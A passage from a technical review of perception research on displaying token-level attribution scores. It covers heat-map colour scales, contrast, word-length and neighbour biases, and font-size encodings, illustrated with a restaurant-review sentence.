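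Rescaling is risky even for area, because the exponents differ. To make one square look twice as large as another, a designer would need to give it 2.22 times the area if the exponent is 0.87, as found for map symbols, but 5.1 times if it is 0.424. Lee and colleagues offer their figure as a practical value for calibration. The two corrections are so far apart that it would be unwise to use either without testing it on the actual display.

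Length had an exponent of 0.759, lower than the usual value near 1. The lines in this task grew in both directions from the centre, and people overestimated the short ones. They judged length more accurately when one end was fixed, which gives bars that start from a shared baseline an advantage over bars centred under words.

The discriminability task measured how small a difference people could detect. Participants saw two marks side by side, at most 10 points apart, and said whether they were the same. At low values, small differences in length and area were the easiest to see, and differences in lightness were among the hardest. Near white, differences in lightness became the easiest to see. Differences in saturation became steadily harder to see as the colour became stronger. In a heat map that starts from white, two pale words may therefore be easier to tell apart than two strongly coloured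 words with the same difference in score.

The separability task measured how much a second, irrelevant channel interfered with reading the first. When lightness varied, the typical error for saturation rose from 15 to 22 points, but varying saturation had little effect on judgements of lightness. Varying the colour of a line hardly affected judgements of its length. This is some evidence that bars can be coloured by sign, with blue for positive and red for negative, without making their length much harder to read, although the experiment varied lightness and saturation, not hue.

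The fourth task was pop-out, or spotting an odd mark at a glance. People were right about 92% of the time with area and nearly as often with hue. Lightness was about 13 percentage points below hue. The conditions were ideal, because participants knew which property to watch and all the other marks were identical. Contrast is much weaker in a sentence where every word has a different size, so the advantage of area may shrink there.

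The accuracy task also favoured length and area over colour, because people could judge lengths and areas against a frame but had to remember the range of colours from a reference shown earlier. The differences in accuracy between channels could therefore change in a text with a colour legend beside it and no frames around the bars. Each person also gave only two estimates per channel, on an uncalibrated screen.

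### Angles in dials and pie slices

A designer with little space might put a small dial beside each word. The needle could lie flat for a score of zero and stand upright for the largest score. The word "so", with half the score of "funny", would then get a needle at 45 degrees. The designer could instead use a pie slice, with a full circle for "funny" and a half circle for "so".

Lee and colleagues found that people read tilt about as accurately as position when only tilt varied, but in the older experiments people judged pie slices clearly less accurately than bars. This is probably because a slice with a wider angle also has a longer edge and a greater area, and readers may go by the area, which they judge badly. In the separability task, varying a mark's area raised the typical error for tilt from 9 points to 27, about what random answers would produce.

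Area is probably not the whole explanation. The power law for area has an exponent below 1, so a slice half as large as another should look more than half as large. But Cleveland and McGill's participants tended to underestimate the smaller slice when its true value was between 25% and 50% of the larger.

A dial can also be ambiguous. In the redrawing experiment of McColeman and colleagues, the angle ran from nearly 0 to 180 degrees, so the largest value was a flat line, just like the smallest. When people redrew the largest value, 46% of the responses stayed at the starting position near zero. The researchers think most participants had mistaken 180 degrees for 0. If a dial spans half a turn and has no visible pivot, readers could mistake the most important word in a sentence for the least important.

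A dial for text should therefore use a needle instead of a slice, turn no more than 90 degrees, and stay the same size beside every word. Even then, middle scores would be the hardest to tell apart, because people notice small changes in angle best near horizontal and vertical. Slanted letters also show scores by angle, but over a much narrower range. These experiments give no reason to prefer a dial to a bar, except where there is no room for the bar.

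### Whole images and single words

Lee and colleagues respond to the weaknesses of a single ranking by measuring more tasks. Reda and colleagues, also writing in August 2026, argue that more measurements of this kind will not help. A ranking describes the rule that turns data into marks, but readers see an image, which also depends on the data and on small details of the drawing. The same channel can therefore work well in one picture and badly in another.

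They illustrate this with letters. Finding a Q among many Os is easy, but finding an O among many Qs is slow. Making all the letters bold makes the second search much easier. The channel is the same in all three searches, so a ranking of channels cannot predict the change in difficulty.

As an alternative, they propose computer models of early human vision. Their model calculates about 1,000 statistics of an image, such as how strong its edges are in each direction and at each scale. They trained a simple classifier on these statistics to pick the scatterplot with the stronger correlation. The classifier was trained without any human answers, but it needed about the same difference between two plots as people do. Like people, it became more sensitive as the correlations grew stronger.

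The match is impressive, but it covers only one task with one kind of chart. Reda and colleagues have not yet shown that the model can be used to distinguish good designs from bad ones. The model does not include memory or attention, and they accept that it cannot fully replace studies with people. It is not yet a reliable guide for choosing how to display token scores.

Their argument depends heavily on the claim that people seldom care about individual values. This is plausible for scatterplots, but people reading token scores often do care. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a person's name counted as much as the alleged crime. This is close to Cleveland and McGill's task, in which people judged the ratio between two marked items.

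For this task, the case for ranking visual properties by accuracy is strong, because studies with different people, equipment and pictures gave similar results. People read position more accurately than length in a laboratory experiment in 1984 and in an online one in 2010. Both experiments with pie slices found that people read them less accurately than bars. People also read area poorly in 1986, in 2010 and, before correction, in 2026. A designer who has to choose between bars and circles for comparing two words therefore has good reason to choose bars.

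Words in a sentence differ from isolated marks because they have different widths, stand among other coloured words and may be on different lines. Cleveland and McGill noticed a similar problem on shaded maps, where Texas looks imposing and Rhode Island is hard to see, because the amount of ink depends on a state's area as well as its value. In Schuff and colleagues' experiment with random scores, readers' ratings likewise shifted with word length. For readers who need exact values, Reda and colleagues suggest a table of numbers.

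This reply shows that a ranking cannot predict how large the errors will be in a given text. However, neither the reply nor any experiment described here shows that people compare two words more accurately with circles or colours than with bars. The ranking is therefore a sensible starting point for comparisons between individual words, as long as the designer then tests the display on real sentences.

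The critique is much stronger for phrases and whole sentences. McColeman and colleagues review experiments in which the best channel changed when people had to combine many values. In one, which used charts of values over time, people found the minimum, maximum or range best from position, but judged averages best from a colour scale that varied both lightness and saturation. In another, people compared averages equally well using colour or position, although position was better for single values. A heat map might therefore be a good way to show which half of a review mattered more, even if it is a poor way to compare the importance of single words such as "so" and "funny".

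### Which channel for which task

The table applies these results to the five reading tasks. "E" marks a cell based on an experiment with that task, "R" one based on an experiment with a related task, and "I" an inference without a direct test. All the experiments used charts or plain marks, so none of the cells measures how people read words. For finding the largest value, most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people spotted one odd mark among identical ones, which is easier than finding the top score in a sentence where all the scores differ.

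| Channel | Find the largest | Compare two | Rank | Estimate a ratio | Judge a phrase as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on a common baseline | Good (E) | Good (E) | Good (I) | Best (E) | No better than colour for averages (R) |
| Length without a common baseline | Moderate at a glance (R) | Good (E) | Good if the steps are large (I) | Worse than position (E) | Unknown |
| Angle | Moderate at a glance (R) | Good if the difference is large (E) | Good if the steps are large (I) | Worse than position in pie charts (E) | Unknown |
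| Area | Best at a glance (R) | Good (E) | Good if the steps are large (I) | Poor, with a strong bias (E) | Unknown |
| Lightness | Weak at a glance (R) | Best near white, poor in darker shades (E) | Only if the steps are large (I) | Poor (R) | Good for averages, combined with saturation (R) |
| Saturation | Weak at a glance (R) | Better for pale colours than for strong ones (E) | Only if the steps are large (I) | Poor (R) | Good for averages, combined with lightness (R) |

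## Colouring the background of words

People are bad at reading ratios from colour, yet all five libraries compared earlier use it to show token scores. A coloured background leaves the words in place and at their normal size, and the reader can take in a whole sentence at once. How well this works depends partly on the colour scale and partly on things unrelated to the scores, such as the length of a word and the colours next to it.

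### From a score to a colour

Schuff and colleagues used a scale from white to red. They specified the colours in HSV, which describes a colour with one number each for hue, saturation and value (roughly, brightness). They kept the hue at red and the value at its maximum, and set the saturation equal to the word's score. A score of 0 gave a white background, 0.5 gave a half-saturated red, and 1 gave pure red.

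Equal steps in saturation do not look equal. CIELAB, a colour system designed to make equal numerical differences look about equally large, gives each colour a lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and a chroma, which measures how colourful it is. The table shows both for the red scale, the lightness of a blue scale built the same way, and the contrast between each background and black letters.

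| Score | Lightness of red | Chroma of red | Black text on red | Lightness of blue | Black text on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 21:1 | 100 | 21:1 |
| 0.25 | 83 | 25 | 13.5:1 | 79 | 12.1:1 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 53 | 8.6:1 | 59 | 6.4:1 |
| 0.75 | 57 | 84 | 6.1:1 | 41 | 3.4:1 |
| 1 | 53 | 105 | 5.3:1 | 32 | 2.4:1 |

Red loses 47 points of lightness over the whole scale, 32 of them in the first half and only 4 in the last quarter. Chroma rises more evenly, so near the top the colour becomes more vivid but hardly any darker. Lee and colleagues found in experiments that differences in saturation were harder to see in stronger colours. Words with scores of 0.75 and 1 are therefore likely to look more alike than words with scores of 0 and 0.25.

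A designer can make lightness change evenly with the score by using a nonlinear saturation scale. A word with a score of 0.5 would need a saturation of about 35%, instead of 50%, to be halfway in lightness between white and pure red. Its chroma would then be only about a third of the maximum, so readers who judge by vividness would underrate the word. Schuff and colleagues tested only the linear scale, so their results don't show which scale people read better.

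### Two colours for positive and negative scores

Displays that distinguish positive from negative scores usually give each sign its own hue, with white at zero. If the score furthest from zero in the restaurant sentence gets the full colour, "unfriendly" (−0.55) has a pure red background and "funny" (0.50) has a blue one with a saturation of 91%. The red has a lightness of 53 and the blue 34, so the background of "funny" is much darker, although its score is closer to zero. Readers who take darker to mean stronger will rank the two words in the wrong order.

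One remedy is to end the blue scale for positive scores at a saturation of about 57%, where blue is as light as pure red. The match is not perfect, because pure red is still more colourful, with a chroma of 105 against 84 for the blue.

Captum uses red and green, which are hard to tell apart for people with the most common kinds of colour blindness. Red and blue are safer. According to Stone's *In Color Perception, Size Matters* (2012), people with the more common kinds of colour blindness perceive lightness normally, and many of them can see strong colours but have difficulty with pastel or greyish ones. They should therefore be able to follow a single hue that darkens as the score rises. With two hues, they may not be able to tell whether a weak score is positive or negative, because both colours are close to white. A small plus or minus next to the word would show the sign without relying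 on colour.

### Keeping the text readable

The contrast ratios in the table come from a formula that web designers use:

contrast = (*Y*₁ + 0.05) / (*Y*₂ + 0.05)

*Y*₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and *Y*₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Luminance is the amount of light, weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each colour. Pure red has a luminance of about 0.213, so black letters on it have a contrast ratio of 5.3:1. On pure blue, with a luminance of only 0.072, the ratio falls to 2.4:1.

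Stone mentions 3:1 and 10:1 as ratios in international legibility standards, and black on pure blue falls below both. Her rule of thumb for small text is a difference in CIELAB lightness of 30 points for "easily readable" and 60 for "robustly readable". Black on pure blue just passes the first threshold, at 32 points. By either measure, the word with the highest positive score becomes the hardest word in the sentence to read.

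White letters would raise the contrast on pure blue to 8.6:1, but on pure red they would lower it from 5.3:1 to 4.0:1. A program that switches from black to white letters partway up the blue scale also creates a visual jump where the scores change only slightly. Ending the blue scale at 57% saturation avoids both problems, because black letters then have the same contrast on the strongest blue as on the strongest red.

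For backgrounds behind text, Stone recommends far paler colours, with a lightness between 90 and 96, or somewhat lower for blue and purple. The red scale drops below 90 at a saturation of about 15%, so a designer who followed this advice strictly would have to fit every score into the palest seventh of the scale. Her advice comes from her experience designing colours for business software and concerns large shaded areas such as table rows. A few strongly coloured words are easier to tolerate, but a long document in which most words are coloured is close to the case she describes.

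The same colour looks weaker on a small patch than on a large one, partly because screens and eyes both blend it with its surroundings. Stone shows a set of pale colours that are easy to tell apart as table shading but nearly indistinguishable as small squares in a menu. The standard CIELAB measurements are based on a patch about as wide as a thumb joint held at arm's length, and most coloured words are smaller than that. In 12-point typewriter-style letters, "so" is about 5 mm wide and "unfriendly" is about 25 mm. The two words could look different even with the same colour code. For the same reason, a legend should show its colours on patches the size of a word.

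### Asking readers about random colours

In their experiment with random scores, Schuff and colleagues had 50 crowd workers rate one word in each of 150 short review sentences (about 11 tokens at most), from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The researchers told the workers that an AI system had judged the sentiment of each sentence, and that redder words had influenced it more. All letters were equally wide, so a word's coloured area was proportional to its number of characters.

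Each person saw the sentences in a different order and with new random scores. Long words were therefore no more likely to be dark red than short ones, so the scores cannot explain higher ratings for long words.

The researchers then repeated the study in German with 25 people and 150 new sentences, and this time the supposed AI system was checking facts.

In 2023, a year after the first study, Jacovi and colleagues tested longer English text. The same five researchers had run the first study, with a different first author, so this is not a fully independent replication. They used 150 Wikipedia sentences, again with a supposed fact-checking system. One group of 64 people saw random scores, and another group of 36 saw real SHAP scores, divided by the largest score so that the colours covered the full range.

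The rating a person gives may not match what they see. Someone may see correctly that a full stop is dark red but rate it low because they don't believe it mattered. A given colour also has no correct rating, since one person may reasonably rate a half-saturated word 3 and another 5. The evidence of distortion is that words with the same colour get systematically different ratings.

### How a GAMM separates the influences

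To separate the influences on a rating, the researchers used a generalised additive mixed model, or GAMM, in both papers. The model assumes that each rating comes from a hidden sense of importance, which is a sum of several parts:

hidden importance = colour curve + word-length curve + sentence-length curve + … + personal adjustment

Each curve shows how one factor raises or lowers the ratings while the others stay the same. An ordinary linear regression would fit a straight line to each factor, so it could not show an effect that rises and then falls. A GAMM can fit a bend, but it penalises complicated curves. If a factor explains nothing, its curve shrinks towards a flat line.

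The personal adjustment allows for people who rate everything highly and people who respond more strongly to colour than others. Without it, a few generous raters could distort the results. In the English study, these differences between people were large, while the choice of sentence had no detectable effect once the model had accounted for the other factors.

Finally, the model divides the hidden scale into seven ranges, one for each possible rating. In the English study, hidden values from 3.29 to 5.15 correspond to a rating of 4, and values from 5.15 to 7.1 to a rating of 5. The ranges can differ in width because the step from 6 to 7 may mean more to people than the step from 3 to 4. The model of Schuff and colleagues also allows the effect of one factor to depend on another, so word length can matter more at some colour strengths than at others.

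### Long words, long sentences and practice

Saturation had by far the largest effect in the English study. Ratings rose with saturation along the whole scale, except for scores around 1. That exception fits the small change in lightness at the top of the red scale, although Schuff and colleagues do not draw that connection. Heat maps therefore do communicate scores, but the other factors shift how people read them.

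The table lists the other factors the researchers tested. "Yes" means that ratings varied with the factor more than chance would easily explain, and a dash means that the researchers reported no result.

| Factor | English reviews, random scores | German sentences, random scores | Wikipedia, random scores | Wikipedia, SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
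| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rank of the word's colour in its sentence | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | – | – | – |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | No | No |

Word length has the best support among the visual factors. In English, importance ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell, while in German they rose and levelled off at about 15. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured area of longer words, but area cannot explain the fall. The fall grew stronger until about the 55th sentence of the English study and then weakened. Since the fall did not appear in German, designers should put more trust in the finding that very short words seem less important than their colours indicate.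 A third study by the same team also found a word-length effect with integrated gradients.

Practice also affected ratings in all four experiments. In the English study, people's ratings of the same colours kept rising over the 150 sentences, while the German ratings levelled off about halfway. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people start with cautious ratings to leave room for stronger colours, then settle once they have seen the range. The German sentences were longer and each showed more colours, which may be why people settled sooner. If they are right, a few practice sentences covering the full range of colours could help, but the researchers deliberately left out a training phase, so they did not test this.

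Sentence length had an effect only in the two earlier studies, where people gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences. Schuff and colleagues suggest that a long sentence shows a wider range of colours, which makes people hesitate to give any one colour a very high rating. The effect did not appear in either Wikipedia experiment, so it is a weak basis for design.

Rank also has mixed support. In the English study, a word got a lower rating when more of the other words in its sentence had stronger colours, even if its own colour stayed the same. One participant explained a rating of 3 by counting four levels of highlighting and placing the word third. Ranking the colours is a sensible way to find the top word but a poor way to read a score, because the same red can be the strongest colour in one sentence and the third strongest in another. Using one colour range for all sentences makes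 each colour stand for the same score throughout, but readers can still rank the colours within a sentence.

Jacovi and colleagues list capital letters among the effects they reproduced with both kinds of scores. But their statistics for the SHAP experiment show no such effect (*p* = 0.71), so the table has a "No" there.

### When readers have their own opinion

People's own view of a word also affected how important they thought it was to the model. In the English study, words with strongly positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings than nearly neutral words with the same colour. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to substitution, in which people partly answer the easier question of what would matter to them because it is hard to say what mattered to a model. One person gave a red full stop only a 3 because there seemed to be no reason for it to be important.

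The German results suggest something similar for facts. Expressions of time such as "today" got ratings about one point higher on the seven-point scale than punctuation marks of the same colour. For numbers, the difference was slightly smaller. Whether a statement is true often depends on its times and numbers. But the analysis compared more than 30 grammatical roles, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance.

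This is a serious problem for auditing, because the most useful discovery is often a word that should not have mattered. An auditor who sees a strong colour on a full stop or a person's name may discount it because the word seems irrelevant, even though that is why it is worth investigating. A clearer colour scale would not help, since the auditor may already see the colour clearly.

### Very pale colours

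Some people in the English study treated very pale backgrounds as uncoloured. One participant rated a faintly coloured surname 1 and commented, "It probably didn't even notice the last name." Another rated a symbol 1 because it seemed to have no colour. The importance scores ran continuously from 0 to 1, with no division between coloured and uncoloured words.

In the restaurant sentence, "waiter" (0.05) would get a blue background with a saturation of 9% and a lightness of about 93. "The" (0.02) would get one with a lightness of about 97. Stone considers a grey with a lightness of 95 visible as a large background on most modern screens, though less reliably on projectors. The background of "The" would therefore probably look uncoloured, and that of "waiter" might too on a poor screen.

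For scores this small, the mistake may be harmless, but it matters when a reader wants to know whether the model used a word at all, for example when checking whether someone's name influenced it. A designer could give every score above a stated threshold a visible minimum colour, but this would exaggerate the smallest scores that pass. A thin underline for those words would distinguish "small" from "none" without changing the colour scale.

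### Neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues designed their study mainly to test whether the colour of one word changes how people rate the next. They distinguished neighbours that form a phrase with the rated word from those that do not. Two words counted as a phrase if they formed one of the smallest units in the grammar of the sentence and occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia, as "ice hockey" and "New Zealand" do.

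A neighbouring word can affect a word's rating in two ways. Assimilation moves the rating towards the neighbour's score, so a pale word seems more important next to a dark one. Contrast moves the rating away from the neighbour's score, so the pale word seems even less important. The table shows where the researchers found each effect.

| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | Assimilation, if the rated word's score was moderate (0.25–0.75) | No clear effect |
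| Right, same phrase | No clear effect | Assimilation at low scores, contrast at medium scores |
| Left, not a phrase | Contrast | No clear effect |
| Right, not a phrase | Contrast | No clear effect |

With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" would make a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, while an unrelated dark word beside "York" would make it seem less important. The researchers connect this to a psychological theory that people blend the parts together when they attend to the whole, and notice differences when they attend to details. A familiar phrase may encourage them to attend to the whole.

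The pattern changed with SHAP scores, where only a right-hand neighbour in the same phrase had a clear effect. Jacovi and colleagues suggest this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, unlike random scores. The SHAP experiment also had fewer participants (36 instead of 64), so weaker effects would have been easier to miss. In the experiment with random scores, two of the three effects were only just statistically significant, although the pattern stayed similar when the researchers changed their definition of a phrase.

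Together, the experiments are good evidence that neighbouring words can influence ratings, but they do not show that a left-hand neighbour always shifts a rating in a particular direction. The researchers describe the study as proof that the effect exists in one plausible setting, so it would be premature to base a colour correction on it. Giving a fixed phrase such as "New York" one background and one combined score is simpler, and it removes the boundary where the two colours could affect each other.

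### Estimating how many words are coloured

Heat maps can also give a reader an impression of a whole text, such as whether a review contains more words that counted for a label or against it. Correll, Alexander and Gleicher studied a closely related task in *Quantity estimation in visualizations of tagged text* (2013), where people compared the numbers of red and blue words in a text. Longer words biased people towards seeing a larger number, according to *Four types of ensemble coding in data visualizations* (Szafir, Haroz and colleagues, 2016), so five long red words could seem more numerous than five short blue ones.

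Coloured area is a plausible cause. In four experiments reported in *Area, not number, dominates estimates of visual quantities*, Yousif and Keil (2020) found that perceived area strongly influences judgements of number, while area measured mathematically does not. But experiments with dots conflict on the effect of size. In *Grouping effects in numerosity perception under prolonged viewing conditions*, people tended to see smaller dots as more numerous, while other experiments cited in the paper found the opposite. The direct evidence from coloured words is therefore a better guide for text than any general rule about size and number.

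Correll and colleagues also found that adding space between the letters of short words, which made the coloured words longer, improved people's estimates. This could help with a heat map too, but only within limits. Making "so" as wide as "unfriendly" would mean stretching two letters over the space of ten, which would make the text hard to read.

Lightness can mislead people in the same task. Szafir and colleagues cite evidence that darker collections of objects can look more numerous. On a scale with pure red and pure blue ends, blue words are darker than red words with scores of the same size, so readers may overestimate how many words counted in favour of the label. This is another reason to match the lightness of the two colours.

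### "Unfriendly" and "funny"

No one tested the restaurant sentence, and the rating experiments showed only one hue to people without special training. Applying their results to a red and blue display for engineers is therefore partly guesswork. If a single hue showed the size of each score, ignoring its sign, "unfriendly" (0.55) and "funny" (0.50) would have saturations of 100% and 91%. These lie at the top of the red scale, where lightness barely changes and ratings stopped rising steadily. Most readers would probably have trouble telling from colour alone which score was larger.

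Word length might then decide between "unfriendly", which has ten letters, and "funny", which has five. The German curve was still rising at ten letters, so it would favour "unfriendly". The English curve had already passed its peak at eight, so the word's advantage in English is less certain. Both words express strong opinions, which would tend to raise their ratings compared with a neutral word such as "waiter".

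Readers are most likely to underestimate the importance of "so", which has only two letters and little sentiment of its own. Its score is half that of "funny", but its much narrower coloured background could make the difference look larger. If readers do not treat "so funny" as a fixed phrase, the dark background of "funny" could also make "so" look less important, as unrelated neighbouring words did in the experiment with random scores.

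Readers could make the largest error when they compare whole phrases. Suppose a reader judges each phrase by its total amount of colour, roughly the number of letters times the saturation. "Unfriendly" has ten letters at 100%, which gives 10. "So" has two letters at 45% and "funny" has five at 91%, which together give about 5.5. The reader would conclude that "unfriendly" outweighed "so funny" by almost two to one, although "so funny" has the higher total score, 0.75 against 0.55. Real readers are unlikely to follow this rule exactly, but the bias in counting coloured words is in the same direction. To help readers compare phrases, the designer should print each phrase's total score next to it.

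## Changing font size, weight and slant

A designer can also show scores by changing the letters, with larger type, thicker strokes or a steeper slant. In *Taking Word Clouds Apart*, Felix, Franconeri and Bertini (2017) reviewed earlier studies and reported that people intuitively take larger words to be more important. Font size therefore needs little explanation. But a larger word is taller and wider and covers more area, and a reader may judge its size by any of the three.

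### Height, width and area

Suppose a designer sets the restaurant sentence in sizes from 16 to 32 pixels, with the two parts of "unfriendly" merged. A score of zero gets 16 pixels, the strongest score (0.55) gets 32, and the formula ignores the sign:

font size = 16 + 16 × |score| / 0.55

The table shows the result for a typewriter-style font in which every letter is 0.6 times as wide as the font size.

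| Word | Score | Font size | Width | Area, if "so" = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unfriendly | −0.55 | 32 px | 192 px | 9.5 |
| funny | 0.50 | 30.5 px | 92 px | 4.3 |
| so | 0.25 | 23.3 px | 28 px | 1 |
| but | 0.10 | 18.9 px | 34 px | 1.0 |
| waiter | 0.05 | 17.5 px | 63 px | 1.7 |

"Funny" has twice the score of "so", but its font is only 1.3 times as large because even a word with a score of zero gets 16 pixels. It covers about 4.3 times the area. Readers would therefore underestimate the ratio of the scores if they went by font size and overestimate it if they went by area. Area even puts some words in the wrong order, since "waiter" covers more of the page than "so" but has only a fifth of its score.

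Height is ambiguous too. Dhou (2013), in *Toward a better understanding of viewers' perceptions of tag clouds*, defines font size as the height of an invisible block with room for the tallest and the lowest letters, but few words fill that block. "So" reaches only from the baseline, the line on which letters stand, to the height of a small "x". "Funny" has an "f" that rises above that height (an ascender) and a "y" that drops below the baseline (a descender). In Times New Roman at the sizes above, the visible part of "so" is about 11 pixels tall and that of "funny" about 27, a ratio of 2.5.

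### Telling which word is larger

In *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, Alexander, Chang and colleagues (2018) tested how much a word's shape misleads people about its font size. They ran 12 online experiments with 301 participants. In each trial, people saw a word cloud with two words in a darker grey among 40 others, and were asked to click the one with the larger font. A tutorial explained the difference between font size and the space a word takes up, so participants knew to judge only font size.

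The researchers arranged the pairs so that word shape agreed with font size, disagreed with it or was neutral. If "moreover" has a larger font than "zoo", length agrees with font size, because the longer word also has the larger letters. If "zoo" has the larger font, the two disagree. Pairs of equal length are neutral. If length had no influence, people would be equally accurate in all three cases.

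The table gives the accuracy for the smallest difference in font size, which was about 5%, or one pixel for words of 20 pixels.

| What differed besides font size | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of letters (5 or 8), made-up words | 86% | 88% | 75% |
| Number of letters (5 or 8), English words | 99% | 94% | 87% |
| Letter height, made-up words | 97% | 91% | 68% |
| Width, with the same number of letters | 98% | – | 91% |
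| Number of letters, with the same width | 98% | – | 98% |
| Width, with padded boxes around the words | 91% | 93% | 91% |

People compared font sizes more accurately than the poor reputation of word clouds would suggest, but their mistakes were systematic. When two words had the same font size, participants chose the longer one as the larger 59% of the time, and the one with taller letters 67% of the time.

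Letter height caused the most errors. The researchers compared made-up words full of ascenders and descenders with words that had none. In two later experiments of this kind, accuracy in the hardest condition fell to 48% and 49%, no better than guessing. Such extreme pairs are rare in English, since only about 3% of the 25,859 words in the researchers' collection had no ascenders or descenders. But "so" is one of these words, and a display of token scores has to show every word in the text.

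Words with more letters are usually also wider, so either property could have caused the length effect. To separate them, Alexander and colleagues first used pairs of eight-letter words that differed in width by 10 pixels when set at the same size, and width still misled people. When they then used pairs of equal width in which one word had three more letters, the effect disappeared. Readers therefore respond to a word's width, not its number of letters, at least within the small differences that English words allow. A word with many narrow letters, such as "little", should mislead readers less than its letter count suggests.

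Most of the errors came from very small differences in font size. With English words and a difference of two pixels (10%), people were right at least 92% of the time, even when the word in the larger font was shorter. They were therefore not simply comparing areas, because one extra pixel hardly changes which word covers more of the screen. In the experiments on letter height, accuracy stopped improving only when the fonts differed by 20 to 25%. Steps of 25% allow four sizes between 16 and 32 pixels (16, 20, 25 and 31), while steps of 10% allow eight. A designer who needs readers to rank words correctly, whatever the words' shapes, should plan for about four sizes.

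In the restaurant sentence, the font of "funny" is 31% larger than that of "so", and nearly everyone should see which is larger. The font of "unfriendly" is only 5% larger than that of "funny", but "unfriendly" is also the longer word, which makes the difference easier to see. If the two scores were swapped, "funny" would have the larger letters but "unfriendly" would be almost twice as wide, and more readers would pick the wrong word.

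### Finding the largest of many words

Comparing two marked words is easier than searching a whole text for the word with the top score. In two further experiments, Alexander and colleagues asked 38 people to find the word with the largest font in the entire cloud. Either one or four other words were close to it in size, and the rest were smaller.

When the largest word was 5% larger than a single close rival, people found it 95% of the time if it was also longer than the rival, but only 75% of the time if it was shorter. With four close rivals, these figures fell to 83% and 57%. When the largest word was 20% larger, people found it at least 99% of the time, even with four rivals. In the second experiment, which varied the difference in length more widely, accuracy was lowest when the largest word was much shorter than its rivals.

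Font size is therefore a good way to show that one word scores clearly above the rest. It works less well when several words have nearly the same high score, and a designer can check for this before choosing font size. Readers are most likely to miss the top word when it is short and scores only slightly higher than several longer words.

### Padded boxes

Alexander and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They put each word on a filled box that ran from the top of the tallest possible letter to the bottom of the lowest, and added space at the sides so that all boxes at the same font size had the same width. The size of a box then depended only on the font size. The idea came from Correll and colleagues' work on counting coloured words.

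With the boxes, the difference in word width no longer had a detectable effect. At the smallest difference in font size, the 20 participants were right 91 to 93% of the time in all three conditions. The boxes did not make people more accurate overall. When width agreed with font size, accuracy was 91% with boxes, compared with 99% for English words without them. This comparison is rough because different people took part in the two experiments, but the boxes probably remove a helpful cue as well as a misleading one. The researchers call the method a proof of concept and admit that it makes word clouds less attractive.

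Padded boxes are impractical in a sentence because every box needs room for the longest word. "So" is 28 pixels wide in the example, but its box would have to be 140 pixels wide to match the one around "unfriendly". The line would be mostly gaps. The boxes work better in a separate list of the highest-scoring words, where the gaps don't matter.

### Judging how much larger

Readers can choose the larger of two words without judging how much larger it is. One reader may think "funny" is slightly larger than "so" and another may think it is four times as large, but both will click the right word. High accuracy in the experiments of Alexander and colleagues therefore doesn't show whether people can read ratios from font size.

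In *Size Judgment and Comparison in Tag Clouds*, Dhou, Kosara and colleagues asked 65 online participants to judge size ratios directly. Participants saw one word in 12-point type and another in 18, 24, 30 or 36 points, and judged how much bigger the second was on a scale from 1 (the same size) to 6 (six times as large). Each person made 96 judgements, half with the two words alone on the screen and half with them inside a tag cloud (another name for a word cloud). The words were nonsense, so that their meaning could not affect the answers. The table uses the averages from Dhou's dissertation, which describes the experiment in more detail.

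| Font sizes | Ratio of font sizes | Ratio squared | Average answer, words alone | Average answer, in a cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 18 pt | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.15 | 2.24 |
| 12 and 24 pt | 2 | 4 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| 12 and 30 pt | 2.5 | 6.25 | 3.58 | 3.70 |
| 12 and 36 pt | 3 | 9 | 4.31 | 4.47 |

Dhou and colleagues conclude that people overestimated the ratios between font sizes, and that the bias grew with the difference in size. In a dissertation on the same experiment, Dhou concludes that people mostly underestimated them. The conclusions differ because Dhou compares the answers there with the squared ratio. A word in twice the font size is twice as tall and twice as wide, so it covers four times the area. The average answers lie between the ratio of the font sizes and the ratio of the areas, except for the smallest pair, where they roughly match the ratio of the areas.

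When font size represents the score, people's answers should be compared with the ratio of the font sizes. By that measure, they overestimated every ratio by about 40 to 50%. But the question "how much bigger" doesn't specify height or area, so some participants may have compared heights and others areas. Anyone who judged the pair with the largest ratio by area could not have entered 9, because the scale stopped at 6. Without that limit, the averages might have been higher.

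Letter width also mattered in Dhou's study. When the larger word had wider letters, the average answer in a tag cloud was 3.57, compared with 3.21 for a pair without ascenders or descenders. Ascenders and descenders made almost no difference. Alexander and colleagues found a strong effect of letter height, but the results are compatible because both words in each of Dhou's pairs had the same number of ascenders and descenders.

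A second experiment suggests that people don't overestimate font sizes by a fixed amount, so a single correction would not work. Dhou tested 74 students in a laboratory with a smaller word of 18 points. On average, they judged 36-point type to be 3.52 times as large as 18-point type. The online participants had judged 24-point type to be only 2.94 times as large as 12-point type, although the actual ratio was also 2. No single exponent in Stevens' power law fits these answers. People may spread their answers over the scale they have, and a ratio of 2 was the largest in the laboratory experiment but one of the smaller ones online.

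The restaurant sentence shows how misleading a single good result could be. The font sizes of "funny" and "so" have a ratio of 1.31. The students judged a very similar pair, 24 and 18 points, to have a ratio of 2.04, which is almost exactly the ratio between the two words' scores. Their overestimate happens to cancel the effect of the 16-pixel minimum. The font sizes of "funny" and "but" have a ratio of 1.6, which the students would probably have judged to be about 2.7, but the scores of these two words have a ratio of 5.

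### Scaling the area instead

If readers judged words by area, a designer could make each word's area proportional to its score. Maurits, Boers and Knevel tested whether they do in *Lifting the Fog on Word Clouds*, with 234 participants, many of them doctors, lawyers and epidemiologists. Each cloud had five Dutch words in equally wide capitals, stacked in order of frequency. The researchers told participants that the middle word had a frequency of 60 and asked them to estimate the frequencies of the other four. Half of the clouds used a font size proportional to frequency, and the other half used a word area proportional to frequency.

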